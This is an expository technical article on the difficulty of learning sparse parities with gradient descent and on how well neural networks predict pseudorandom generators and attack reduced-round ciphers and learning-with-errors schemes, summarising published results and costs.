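A hundred examples are almost certainly enough to determine the set. Parities over two different sets disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 100 examples, the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is 2.6 × 10^23 × 2^−100, or about 2 × 10^−7.

With ten times as much data, simple algebra finds the set. If each bit is written as 0 or 1 instead of +1 or −1, the label is the sum of the bits in S, counted as 0 if even and 1 if odd. Each example gives a linear equation in the unknowns s_1 to s_1000, where s_i is 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. In a problem with three positions, the input 110 with label 1 means s_1 + s_2 = 1, the input 011 with label 1 means s_2 + s_3 = 1, and the input 111 with label 0 means s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0. Adding the first equation to the third gives s_3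 = 1. The second equation gives s_2 = 0, and the first gives s_1 = 1, so the hidden set contains positions 1 and 3.

This procedure is Gaussian elimination. With 1,010 random examples, the chance that the equations have more than one solution is less than one in a thousand. Solving them takes about 10^9 operations on single bits, which an ordinary computer finishes in under a second. The method does not use sparsity and works equally well if the hidden set has 500 positions.

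### No credit for a near miss

A learner that doesn't use linear equations might instead guess a set T and measure the correlation between the parity over T and the labels, which is the average of their product. Any position in both S and T appears twice in this product and cancels, since a +1 or −1 bit multiplied by itself is 1. This leaves the product of the bits that are in exactly one of the two sets. If S and T differ, this is a product of fair coin tosses, and its average is 0.

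So a guess with nine of the ten positions right predicts the labels no better than chance, just like a guess with none right. Correcting one position at a time does not work, because no change improves the score until the whole set is right. A learner who tests one set at a time has to try about half of the 2.6 × 10^23 sets on average.

Testing a function other than a parity does not help much. A function such as "are most of the bits +1?" can correlate with many parities at once, but only weakly. If functions are thought of as arrows, uncorrelated functions are perpendicular, and the parities are arrows of length 1 that are all perpendicular to each other. Bessel's inequality, a version of Pythagoras's theorem, then implies that the squares of a function's correlations with all the parities add up to at most its own squared length. A function with values between −1 and +1 has length at most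 1, so it can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 parities, and of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000.

### The signal in the gradient

A neural network computes an output p(x) that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent works out how the average loss, a measure of error, would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights so as to reduce it. If the loss is ½(p(x) − y)², where y is the label, the gradient for one weight is

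E[(p(x) − y)·g(x)] = E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[y·g(x)].

Here E is the average over inputs and g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with the weight. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the hidden set, so all the gradient's information about the set is in the second term, the correlation between the label and g.

Let g be the derivative of the model's output with respect to one weight. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) averages the squared correlation between g and the target parity over all N possible targets. By Bessel's inequality, the N squared correlations add up to at most E[g²], so their average is at most E[g²]/N. Summing over all the weights gives a bound of G²/N for any architecture, where G² is the mean squared size of the whole gradient of the output.

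In the example, suppose g has a typical size of 1 for some weight. The average squared signal is then at most 1/(2.6 × 10^23), or 3.8 × 10^−24, so a typical signal is at most about 2 × 10^−12. Arithmetic in the common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding this signal to a number near 1 changes nothing. A 64-bit format would keep it, but the gradient is an average over m sampled examples, which has a random error of about 1/√m. Reducing that error to 2 × 10^−12 takes about 2.6 × 10^23 examples, as many as there are candidate sets.

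Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on parities whose hidden set could have any size, which gives 2^n candidates. The networks had one hidden layer of 10n units, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did not rise above chance in a reasonable time. Gaussian elimination would have found the set from about 40 examples. They noted that the difficulty comes from the random choice of set. If the target is known in advance, for instance the parity of all the bits, a suitable network can learn it.

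### Statistical queries

The argument extends from gradients to any learner that uses only averages. Kearns introduced a model of such learners in 1993. The learner submits a query, a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and +1, and receives a number within some tolerance τ of the true average of φ over the data. It never sees an example. A query can measure, for instance, how often the label is +1 or how often it agrees with the seventh bit. A gradient computed from a very large batch of examples is a list of such answers, one for each weight.

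Since y is +1 or −1, any query φ(x, y) equals a(x) + y·b(x), where a is half the sum of φ(x, +1) and φ(x, −1), and b is half their difference. The average of a does not depend on the hidden set. The average of y·b(x) is the correlation of b with the hidden parity, and by Bessel's inequality its absolute value exceeds τ for at most 1/τ² sets. For all other sets, the average of a is within τ of the true value, so it is an acceptable answer. A learner who keeps receiving that answer can rule out at most 1/τ² sets with each query.

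For a learner that makes T queries with tolerance τ, T/τ² therefore has to be about as large as the number of sets. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states this bound as T/τ² ≥ Ω(n^k), meaning at least some constant multiple of n^k when k is fixed. A million examples allow a tolerance of roughly 0.001. At that tolerance, each answer rules out at most a million of the 2.6 × 10^23 sets, so the learner needs at least 2.6 × 10^17 queries. A network with a million weights makes a million queries per step, so it would need 2.6 × 10^11 steps with a million examples in each.

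This proof uses no unproven assumption, but the bound makes sparse parity formally hard for these learners only when k grows with n. If k stays at 10 while n grows, n^10 is a polynomial, so even exhaustive search formally counts as efficient. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved the corresponding result for gradient descent with large batches and modest noise, which can learn random k-sparse parities in polynomial time if and only if k stays bounded.

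### What small batches change

The query bound doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination because it uses each example individually, as an equation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the form of gradient descent used in practice, computes each step from a small batch of examples, and in principle it can use them individually too.

Abbe and Sandon showed that SGD with one example per step can learn anything an efficient learning algorithm can learn. They constructed a network whose starting weights make the training steps carry out the algorithm's computation. These weights do not depend on the rule to be learned, and the construction tolerates some noise. Such a network could in effect run Gaussian elimination to learn a parity over 500 hidden bits, which full gradient descent with the same amount of noise could not learn.

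*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that larger batches can work too if the arithmetic is precise enough. In a batch of b examples, one example can shift the average gradient by only about 1/b, and rounding can erase a shift that small. If SGD rounds gradients to multiples of ρ and bρ is less than 1/8, it can still recover single examples from the averages and simulate any learner that uses samples. If b is much larger than (log n)/ρ², it can do no more than a statistical query learner. With ρ = 1/4096 and n = 1000, the first result covers batches below 512 and the second covers batches far above 10^8. SGD's power between those sizes remains unknown.

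The lower bound therefore does not strictly apply to the batches of a few hundred examples common in practice. Ordinary training may still fail to find hidden parities, though. The network that emulates other algorithms is a circuit built by hand, and Abbe and Sandon saw no obvious practical reason to use it instead of the algorithm it emulates. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which favour no input position over any other, so a method that fails on a random set of ten positions also fails on any particular set, such as the first ten. Abbe and Sandon conjectured that if a random network's output has a negligible correlation with the target, then a polynomial number of steps of gradient descent or SGD will fail, even without noise.

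### Flat curves that hide progress

When n and k are small, ordinary training does find the hidden set. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations, from single neurons to layers of 1,000 units, on every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. They drew new examples at every step, in batches of 1 to 1,024. The hardest of these problems has 27,405 candidate sets. For every combination of settings, SGD with at least one learning rate reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 random trials. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also succeeded but needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a small multiple of k, which is close to what the query bound allows, but the exponent rose at larger n.

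Accuracy stayed at chance for most of training, then rose quickly to 100%. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that the network had found the answer by random search, though the accuracy curve looks that way. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, yet no run finished early in a million trials of one setting. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw. Widening the network brought diminishing returns, whereas doubling the number of random searchers should halve the search time.

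Suppose a single neuron outputs the weighted sum of its input bits when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and all its weights start at 1. Training aims to increase the correlation between the neuron's output and the label. The initial gradient for weight i is the correlation between the label times bit i and a function that is 1 when the sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. If i is in S, bit i cancels one factor of the label and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If i is not in S, it adds a factor and makes a parity of k + 1 bits. The function correlates slightly with small parities and less with larger ones, so training initially changes the weights in S slightly more. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

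For k = 10 and n close to 1000, the known formula for these correlations gives a push of about 1.3 × 10^−12 to each weight in S and about a hundredth of that, 1.2 × 10^−14, to each of the others. The gradient on a single example is typically about 0.7 in size, so it takes some 3 × 10^23 examples just to bring the random error down to the size of the larger push. For n = 30 and k = 3, the difference between the two pushes is large enough to detect within a few thousand steps.

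Barak and colleagues tracked individual weights during training and saw the relevant ones grow steadily while accuracy stayed flat. Accuracy improved only once these weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. They could also follow progress by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew much faster when the labels followed a parity than when they were random.

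They proved that such a plateau occurs in an idealised network that splits the inputs into k blocks, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums together. The hidden set has one position in each block. In the idealised case of very small steps and exact averages, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, while the irrelevant weights do not change. If all the weights start at 1, a relevant weight w grows at the rate w^(k−1), slowly at first and then explosively. With n = 1000 and k = 10, each block has 100 inputs, and the network predicts well only after the relevant weight reaches about 10, the typical size of the sum of the other 99 terms. By then, only about a hundred-millionth of the total training time remains. The accuracy curve would look flat for nearly the whole run even though the relevant weights were growing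 from the first step.

### Reaching the query bound

For more conventional networks with one hidden layer, Barak and colleagues proved that SGD succeeds with about n^(k+1) examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) lowered this to about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network has 2^Θ(k) hidden neurons regardless of n, and each neuron raises its weighted sum to the power k.

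This choice lets a small network represent the parity exactly. For k = 2, the combination (x_1 + x_2)² + (−x_1 − x_2)² − (x_1 − x_2)² − (−x_1 + x_2)² equals 8·x_1·x_2, which is 8 times the parity. In general, 2^k neurons, one for each pattern of signs on the k relevant inputs, produce k!·2^k times the parity. For k = 10, that takes 1,024 neurons.

The training method is a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient. If the average gradient for a weight exceeds a threshold, the weight moves by a fixed amount in the corresponding direction; otherwise it gets no gradient update. All weights also shrink slightly at every step. The relevant weights therefore grow at the same pace, while those that receive only noise shrink toward zero. Each step uses a new batch of about n^(k−1) examples, and on the order of k·log n steps are enough.

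Learning from n^(k−1) examples is consistent with the lower bound of n^k queries, because each example counts as many queries. One example gives a gradient entry for each of the n weights of each of the 2^Θ(k) hidden neurons, and each entry counts as one query. The n^(k−1) examples therefore count as 2^Θ(k)·n^k queries, which matches the bound up to logarithmic factors and the factor that depends on k. For n = 1000 and k = 10, the formula n^(k−1) gives 10^27 examples, more than there are candidate sets, because it leaves out factors that depend on k. It describes how the number of examples grows with n and does not make this case feasible.

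*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) measures a network's width by the number of independent directions needed to approximate its neurons' outputs, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count as one. Once the set is known, a network needs only about k neurons to represent a parity. To find the set from gradients with error τ, it needs a starting width of about n^(k−1)·τ², up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on k, so a learner with more accurate gradients can start with a narrower network. This result applies to learners whose weights do not change when the gradient contains no signal. It ignores the signs of the weights, which do not affect the size of a parity's signal.

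The trade-off arises because a neuron can be connected to fewer inputs. A neuron connected to a pool of s inputs gets a signal of order s^(−(k−1)/2) from a parity whose other relevant positions all lie in the pool. When k = 10, shrinking the pool from 1000 inputs to 100 makes the signal about 30,000 times stronger, but covering every set of nine positions then takes on the order of a billion pools. If averaging over N fresh examples reduces the error to 1/√N, the width multiplied by N must be about n^(k−1). Singh and colleagues caution that this last step is exact only while the network's first layer stays fixed. In their experiments, with k = 3 and n from 5 to 11, the total width summed over all steps until a run succeeded grew roughly as n², as their formula predicts. This range is too small to say much about larger problems.

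Learning parity can remain hard even when the loss has no spurious local minima, which are points where the network is wrong but every small change raises the loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies such a case, a network built as a balanced binary tree of small units that can compute the parity of all n bits. From a state in which the network has learned half of the parity, every downhill path is of order at least n/2. Roughly speaking, a small step of size t lowers the loss by only about t^(n/2), which is far too little for a learner to detect.

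Current training methods still handle only small parities. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a plain three-layer network and a small transformer with about 35 times as many weights on parities in which half of the n bits were relevant. With 10,000 training steps and 8,000 examples, both learned reliably up to n = 16. The plain network reached n = 22 with 80,000 examples. At that size there are 705,432 possible sets of relevant bits, and Gaussian elimination would find the right one from about 32 examples.

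The transformer did worse with more data. Beyond n = 10 it failed when every batch contained new examples, and at n = 18 it could not fit a training set of 80,000 examples in 10,000 steps. With 100,000 steps it fitted them and predicted new labels perfectly. Paren concludes that varied data slows the transformer's training on parities without lowering the accuracy it can eventually reach. A 2025 theoretical result by Han and Ghoshdastidar suggests that transformers should find the relevant positions more efficiently than plain networks, but in Paren's experiments the plain networks needed fewer weights and less computation than the transformer.

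These limits apply when inputs are uniformly random and the learner sees only the final label. Skewed inputs, a curriculum of easier problems, or a chain of intermediate steps can change the outcome.

### What label noise does

Suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%. The pattern survives, as it did in Dennett's noisy frames, because it still gives a shorter description of the data. Listing 10,000 labels takes 10,000 bits, while naming the set and recording which labels are wrong takes about 4,768 (78 for the set and about 4,690 for the errors). About 300 examples are still enough to distinguish the true parity from all the others.

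Gaussian elimination no longer finds the parity when each equation has a 10% chance of being wrong, because adding equations compounds their errors. The sum of two such equations is wrong 18% of the time. If an equation is right with probability ½ + ½e, its edge is e, so each original equation has an edge of 0.8. Adding equations multiplies their edges. The sum of 100 equations has an edge of about 2 × 10^−10, and solving for 1000 unknowns combines hundreds of them. Elimination would still work on 1000 equations that all happened to be right, but the chance of picking such a set is 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^−46.

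Sparsity makes the example easier than this figure implies. A solver can guess that all ten positions lie in a random pool of 95 inputs and that the labels of 95 chosen examples are all correct. Both guesses are right about once in 6 × 10^14 attempts. Because some of the resulting systems of equations have no unique solution, the search takes about 2 × 10^15 small Gaussian eliminations, each followed by a quick check on other examples. A large cluster of graphics processors could finish that in days. With k = 20, the same method needs about 10^24 attempts.

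When the hidden set can be any size, finding it from noisy labels is called learning parity with noise. In 2000 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found the first algorithm that beats exhaustive search by more than a constant factor in the exponent. It divides the inputs into blocks, finds pairs of examples that agree on a whole block, and adds them, which turns that block into zeros. A few rounds leave equations with a single unknown, each built from far fewer examples than Gaussian elimination would combine. A majority vote over many such equations gives the unknown.

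Larger blocks need fewer rounds, which preserves more of the edge, but finding matching pairs then takes more examples. With n = 1000 and 10% noise, seven rounds combine 128 examples and leave an edge of about 4 × 10^−13. Each round must cancel about 143 inputs, so finding matches takes around 2^143 examples. In general, the algorithm takes time and data of about 2^(n/log n), up to a constant in the exponent. In 2005 Vadim Lyubashevsky reduced the number of examples to slightly more than n, but this increased the time to about 2^(n/log log n). Later refinements improve the constants, but no known algorithm comes close to polynomial time.

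In 2012, Gregory Valiant showed how to lower the exponent in the time needed to find a k-sparse parity from k to about 0.8k when the noise rate is constant. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe a running time of n^Ω(k), with an exponent at least proportional to k, is unavoidable even when very few labels are wrong. Michael Alekhnovich first stated this conjecture explicitly in 2003. Like the security of AES, it is an assumption supported by failed attempts to refute it.

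Noise rules out the one fast method but has little effect on learners that use averages. Flipping 10% of the labels at random multiplies every correlation by 0.8, so the learner needs somewhat more data but follows the same procedure. Barak and colleagues found that their networks still learned small parities with a constant rate of label noise. In Paren's experiments, where 60% to 100% of the labels were correct, plain networks often memorised the wrong labels and then predicted poorly, while transformers tolerated noise better but handled large parities worse.

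For parities, detecting the pattern is about as hard as recovering it. Suppose a program can distinguish examples with noisy parity labels from examples with coin-toss labels. To find out whether position 7 belongs to the hidden set, we can replace bit 7 of every input with a fresh coin toss and keep the labels. If position 7 is not in the set, the labels still follow the same noisy parity. If it is, the labels depend on a bit that is no longer in the data, so they are indistinguishable from coin tosses. Running the program on the altered data therefore shows whether position 7 is in the set, and repeating this for all 1000 positions recovers the whole set. So if no efficient program can find the hidden set, none can detect that the labels have a pattern.

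Cryptographers have built several encryption schemes on this problem, and a version that replaces even and odd with remainders modulo a larger number underlies much of lattice cryptography.

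## Neural networks trained on pseudorandom numbers and ciphers

A learner that has the rule for a sparse parity almost right still predicts no better than chance. Many other rules for making data look random leave partial regularities that a network can build on. For example, the last digits may repeat after a short cycle, or a few rounds of scrambling may leave a slight bias. Trained networks have recovered a good deal from these generators, but much less from constructions designed to resist attack.

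### Linear congruential generators

A linear congruential generator computes each number from the previous one by the rule

x_(t+1) = (a·x_t + c) mod m.

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a seed of 1, the sequence is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, then repeats. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once, but the last binary digit alternates between 1 and 0, and the last two binary digits repeat every four steps. Whenever m is a power of 2 and the generator has its longest possible period, the last k binary digits repeat every 2^k steps.

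Tao, Doshi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences (*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, 2025). They tested each model on values of a and c absent from its training data, so it had to work out the sequence from the numbers it had just seen. With m fixed at 2,048, a one-layer transformer learned the task from 100,000 sequences. For larger moduli, up to 2^32, they used two layers and about a million combinations of a and c. These models reached 100% accuracy when given enough earlier terms. The number of terms needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many.

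Tao and colleagues also worked out how the one-layer network makes its predictions. Internally, it groups numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 4 and higher powers of 2, which amounts to writing them in binary, although its inputs were whole numbers. To predict the number at position t, it gives most weight to the number 2^k places earlier, for the largest k that fits, and copies its last k binary digits. In the small example above, 9 comes eight places after 1, and their binary forms 1001 and 0001 share the last three digits. The network uses other earlier positions to work out the remaining top digit. Its accuracy rises in steps at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, as each new digit becomes available.

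Sequences whose modulus was absent from training were harder to predict. The task required at least three layers, and for moduli up to 2^16 the researchers used six layers and about four million training sequences. They measured how many numbers the model needed to reach 60% accuracy, a lower threshold than before. One component of a smaller model of this type tracked the largest number so far as an estimate of the modulus. When the researchers replaced its output with its output for a modulus of 1,024, the model often predicted numbers below 1,024.

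Algebra solves the same problem with far less data. If m is known, three consecutive numbers are enough. The first three numbers in the example differ by 7 and then 3, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 16. This gives a = 5, and then c = 8 − 5 = 3. If m is unknown, the next two differences, −1 and −5, help to find it. Both 7 × (−1) − 3² and 3 × (−5) − (−1)² equal −16, and such combinations are always multiples of m. The algebra works equally well for any multiplier a that gives the longest period, whereas the networks did worse on multipliers that score well on the spectral test, the traditional measure of a generator's quality.

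### Permuted congruential generators

A permuted congruential generator (PCG) runs the same rule but keeps the numbers hidden and outputs only a scrambled part of each. NumPy, a widely used Python numerical library, uses a PCG with a 128-bit hidden state by default. Tao and Barkeshli (2025) studied small PCGs in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. Their 16-bit version XORs the upper eight bits of the hidden number into the lower eight (XOR gives 1 where two bits differ) and keeps only the eight resulting bits. It then rotates these by an amount determined by the hidden number's top three bits. This mixes the low bits, which have short cycles, with high bits, which have long ones.

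A transformer with four layers and about 50 million weights learned to predict the output. For the 16-bit generator, its predictions were nearly perfect after 128 outputs, even on unseen values of a and c. In a separate test, the generator released only the top digit of each hidden number, without scrambling, and the model predicted that digit with 95% accuracy by the 256th output. The largest generator had a 22-bit state and 11-bit outputs. After training on about four million sequences, or 5.4 billion numbers, the model was right 92.6% of the time at position 1,279, compared with once in 2,048 for random guessing.

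The number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of m, from 128 for m = 2^16 to about 1,000 for m = 2^22. If this trend continued, NumPy's 128-bit generator would require about 9 × 10^18 outputs. In 2020 Charles Bouillaguet, Florette Martinez and Julia Sauvage recovered this generator's hidden state from 64 outputs, using at most 20,000 hours of processor time.

Tao and Barkeshli describe their results as beyond published classical attacks, because those attacks assume that the attacker knows m and a. This is true, but anyone who produces the training sequences has to know m and the scrambling steps. Only a and c are new to the model, and NumPy's a is a published constant. The saving in computation is also smaller once training is counted. By the researchers' formulas, trying every combination of a, c and seed for the 22-bit generator takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations,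 while a trained model processes a sequence in about 8 × 10^10. But the last stage of training alone took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, some ninety times as many as the exhaustive search.

### The Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister, the generator in Python's standard random module, has a much larger state of 19,937 bits, stored as 624 words of 32 bits. Each new word depends only on the words 624, 623 and 227 places back. The generator combines these with shifts and XORs, then mixes the bits of the result before outputting it. All these operations are linear in the same sense as the parity equations, so every output bit is the parity of some set of state bits. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive full outputs can undo the final mixing and predict everything that follows.

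*Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) describes a neural network that learned this rule. Its trained weights showed that only those three words matter, and the part of the network that computes the new word needs only 65 input bits, one from the oldest word and 32 from each of the others. The network was no faster than the algebraic rule it learned.

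Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, cut a pseudorandom number generator's outputs down to 8, 12 or 16 bits and trained a 12-layer transformer on them. It reached almost 100% accuracy on the training data, but the training sets had at most 4,096 entries. A network with over 100 million weights can memorise that many entries without learning the rule that generated them.

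Li and Zeng also report that a transformer predicted later 8-bit and 12-bit outputs with 70% to 80% accuracy. This would be remarkable for new sequences, since a random guess is right once in 256 or 4,096 attempts. But they describe the test only by the ratio of training to test data, 1:10 and 1:20, and do not explain how they kept the two apart. Their model's configuration allows at most 1,024 positions. At 12 bits each, these hold 12,288 bits, which is too few to determine the generator's state. The accuracy may therefore reflect what the network memorized during training. The study does not establish that a transformer can predict the Mersenne Twister from a new seed.

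### Ciphers with fewer rounds

A block cipher scrambles its input by repeating a simple round many times. The smallest version of SPECK has 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds, each of which rotates the two halves of the block, adds them and XORs in a piece of the key. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a network with about 100,000 weights on ten million pairs of SPECK ciphertexts. In half of the pairs, the two plaintexts differed in one particular bit, and in the rest they were unrelated. Every pair used a new random key, so the network could learn only about the cipher itself.

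The network identified the type of pair correctly 92.9% of the time after five rounds, 78.8% after six, 61.6% after seven and 51.4% after eight. Gohr compared it with a method that used a complete table of how likely each difference between the two ciphertexts is, which reached 91.1%, 75.8%, 59.1% and 51.2%. The network did slightly better because it also used the ciphertexts themselves.

To recover a key, an attacker guesses the part used in the last round, undoes that round and checks whether the network now recognises the pairs. Gohr used this method to attack 11 rounds with work equivalent to about 2^38 encryptions, compared with about 2^46 for the best earlier method. A classical attack by Itai Dinur had already covered 14 rounds in 2014, but it took about 2^63 encryptions, about half the work of trying all 2^64 keys.

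In 2021 Adrien Benamira and colleagues showed that the network relied mostly on differences in the last few rounds, and closely matched its accuracy without using a neural network. Zhenzhen Bao and colleagues extended the practical attack to 13 rounds in 2022, mainly by improving one of its classical components. The distinguishers have changed little since then, and seven-round scores published in 2026 are still near 61.5%. The full cipher has 22 rounds, and the signal has almost disappeared by the eighth.

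Networks have done worse against AES, and by the early 2020s none had learned to reproduce even two of the ten rounds of AES-128 from plaintexts and ciphertexts alone. Classical analysis can detect a pattern after three rounds with 256 chosen plaintexts that share 15 of their 16 bytes and take every possible value in the remaining byte. The XOR of the 256 three-round outputs is zero for every key. Finding this pattern required reasoning about how each step treats a whole set of inputs, which is hard to infer from random plaintext-ciphertext pairs.

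*SALSA VERDE* (2023) notes, in a review of machine learning in cryptanalysis, that researchers have also trained networks directly on the outputs of hash functions. The best practical collision attack on SHA-256 covers 31 of its 64 steps and uses conventional methods. No published result shows a neural network, or any other AI system, inverting full SHA-256 or predicting the output of full AES without the key.

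### Learning with errors

Lattice cryptography offers a stronger test, because transformers have recovered secrets there at the dimensions used in practice, though only when the secrets are unusually simple. Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, resembles learning parity with noise but uses remainders modulo a larger number q. A secret s is a list of n whole numbers. Each example consists of a random list a of the same length and the number

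b = a·s + e mod q,

where a·s multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and e is a small random error. With q = 17 and s = (1, 0, 1), the list a = (5, 12, 9) gives 14, and an error of 1 makes b = 15. The search problem is to recover s from many such examples, and the decision problem is to tell them from examples in which b is random.

Gaussian elimination would find s from slightly more than n examples if there were no errors, but with errors and suitable parameter settings, no known classical or quantum algorithm finds s in polynomial time. Kyber, a lattice-based system that NIST standardised in 2024 for exchanging keys, relies on a structured version of the problem. At its lowest security level, q is 3,329 and the secret has 512 entries between −3 and 3.

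*SALSA* (2022) introduced the attack with transformers. It trains a transformer to predict b from the list a for one fixed secret s. If the model predicts better than chance, it has learned something about s, which the attacker can extract by comparing predictions for two lists that differ in one entry. If changing that entry does not affect the prediction, the matching entry of s is probably 0.

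The first version needed millions of examples. According to *NoMod* (2025), it worked only up to dimension n = 128, for secrets of zeros and ones with at most four nonzero entries. *SALSA PICANTE* (2023) starts from 4n examples and combines them to make about four million new ones. A step called lattice reduction chooses the combinations so that the numbers in a become small, although the errors grow. With this preparation, the attack reached n = 350 and about 35 nonzero entries, and later versions reached n = 1,024.

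The preparation removes much of what makes the problem hard. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) found that the attack usually succeeds when most of the products a·s lie between −q/2 and q/2 before the remainder is taken. The problem is then close to ordinary linear regression. Suppose the reduced numbers in a are typically about q/20 in size and the nonzero entries of s are all 1 or −1. With nine nonzero entries, a·s is typically about 0.15q in size and 99.9% of the time falls between −q/2 and q/2. A standard Kyber secret has about 350 nonzero entries, which raises the typical size to about 0.94q. The sum then usually wraps around, and the remainder is within about one part in ten million of uniformly random. The pattern is still present but, as with large parities, the average signal is almost zero.

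In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) compared four attacks at Kyber's lowest settings, using secrets with only a few nonzero entries. The transformer attack recovered one of the ten secrets with nine nonzero entries. This took 28 hours of lattice reduction on 3,216 processors and another 8 hours of training on 256 graphics processors. The chance that a standard Kyber secret has 11 or fewer nonzero entries is below one in 10^230, so these results do not threaten Kyber itself.

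The simpler Cool and Cruel attack did slightly better. Lattice reduction leaves the first columns of the reduced lists nearly as random as before and shrinks the rest. The attack guesses the secret's entries for those first columns by brute force and finds the others by linear regression. It recovered a secret with 11 nonzero entries using 161 processors for the reduction, about a twentieth as many. The classical uSVP search attack, which looks for a shortest vector in a lattice, recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours. A meet-in-the-middle attack took less than an hour on 50 processors, but it solved only the decision problem and handled only up to four nonzero entries.

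In *TAPAS*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison between the transformer attack and Cool and Cruel on larger sets of reduced examples. Each four-layer transformer trained on one GPU for up to three days. The table gives the largest number of nonzero entries in any secret each attack recovered. Binary secrets contain only 0 and 1, while ternary secrets can also contain −1.

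| Dimension n | Size of q | Transformer, binary | Cool and Cruel, binary | Transformer, ternary | Cool and Cruel, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20 bits | 33 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| 512 | 12 bits | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 512 | 28 bits | 9 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 63 | 60 | 45 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 26 bits | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The size of q affects the results more than the choice of attack. At n = 512, the transformer recovered a binary secret with 63 nonzero entries when q had 41 bits, but only one with 6 nonzero entries when q had 12 bits. Lattice reduction can shrink the numbers further relative to q when q is larger. Preparing the data for n = 256 took about 40 million processor hours, or more than 4,000 years on a single processor.

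Machine learning may threaten these systems more through their hardware than through the underlying mathematics. *SALSA VERDE* mentions a successful attack on Kyber that applied machine learning to side channels, such as a chip's power use during a calculation. Such an attack uses information that is not part of the mathematical problem, so it does not show that learning with errors is any easier.

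### Statistical tests and security claims

Software developers often judge a generator by running a fixed set of statistical tests on its output, such as the demanding BigCrush suite. Tao and Barkeshli note that a linear congruential generator passes BigCrush with a state of 88 bits, and a PCG with 49. Cryptanalysts have known since the 1980s how to reconstruct linear congruential generators from a few outputs, even partial ones, using lattice reduction. BigCrush does not include such an attack because its tests check for general irregularities without using the generator's rule. The cryptographic definition of pseudorandomness requires a generator to pass every efficient test, including one written by someone who knows everything except the key.

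Li and Zeng's experiments also show that a sequence can pass most of a fixed set of randomness tests even when its source partly copies what it has seen. They ran NIST's 15 statistical tests on sequences from transformers trained on the Mersenne Twister, and the sequences passed 11. One failure occurred because the model repeated patterns from its training data, which made the output compressible.

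Designers of linear congruential generators, PCGs and the Mersenne Twister aim for good statistics and speed, and do not claim cryptographic security. Networks have predicted linear congruential generators with moduli as large as 2^32, a size used in real software. They have also predicted PCGs, but only ones much smaller than those in use. Networks have succeeded against cryptographic constructions only when researchers weakened them, by removing rounds from a cipher or making the secret sparse.

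Wenger and colleagues found that their attacks on learning with errors recovered secrets with many more nonzero entries when a poor generator produced the random lists a. A system that relies on learning with errors can therefore be less secure if its designers choose a generator only for its statistical properties.

### What a failure to learn proves

A failed training run is weak evidence that data has no learnable pattern, because a change in training can turn failure into success. Tao and Barkeshli's model for the 20-bit PCG was stuck at 4% accuracy when trained from scratch for 75,000 steps. When they started from a model trained on an 18-bit version and mixed in some of that easier data, accuracy reached 97%. Gohr's eight-round result also depended on starting from a network trained on an easier task, because direct training did no better than chance.

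How well a model learns a rule can depend on how the numbers are written. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on a rule from the Collatz problem, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number u with (3u + 1)/2. The models had to predict the result of many steps at once. They reached 99.7% accuracy when the numbers were written in base 24 or 32, but only 25% in base 3. The number of times each operation is applied depends on the input's binary digits, which are easy to read off in base 32. The rule was the same in every base, so the low score in base 3 came from the encoding.

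A learner may also fail on data that another method handles easily, as Gaussian elimination does with large parities. *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (Shafran, Malach and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient-based methods can simulate cryptographic attacks. As with hand-built networks that emulate other algorithms, this does not mean that ordinary training would discover such an attack. An AI system that can write and run programs could, for example, solve the Mersenne Twister's equations directly, even if a transformer trained on the same outputs learned nothing.

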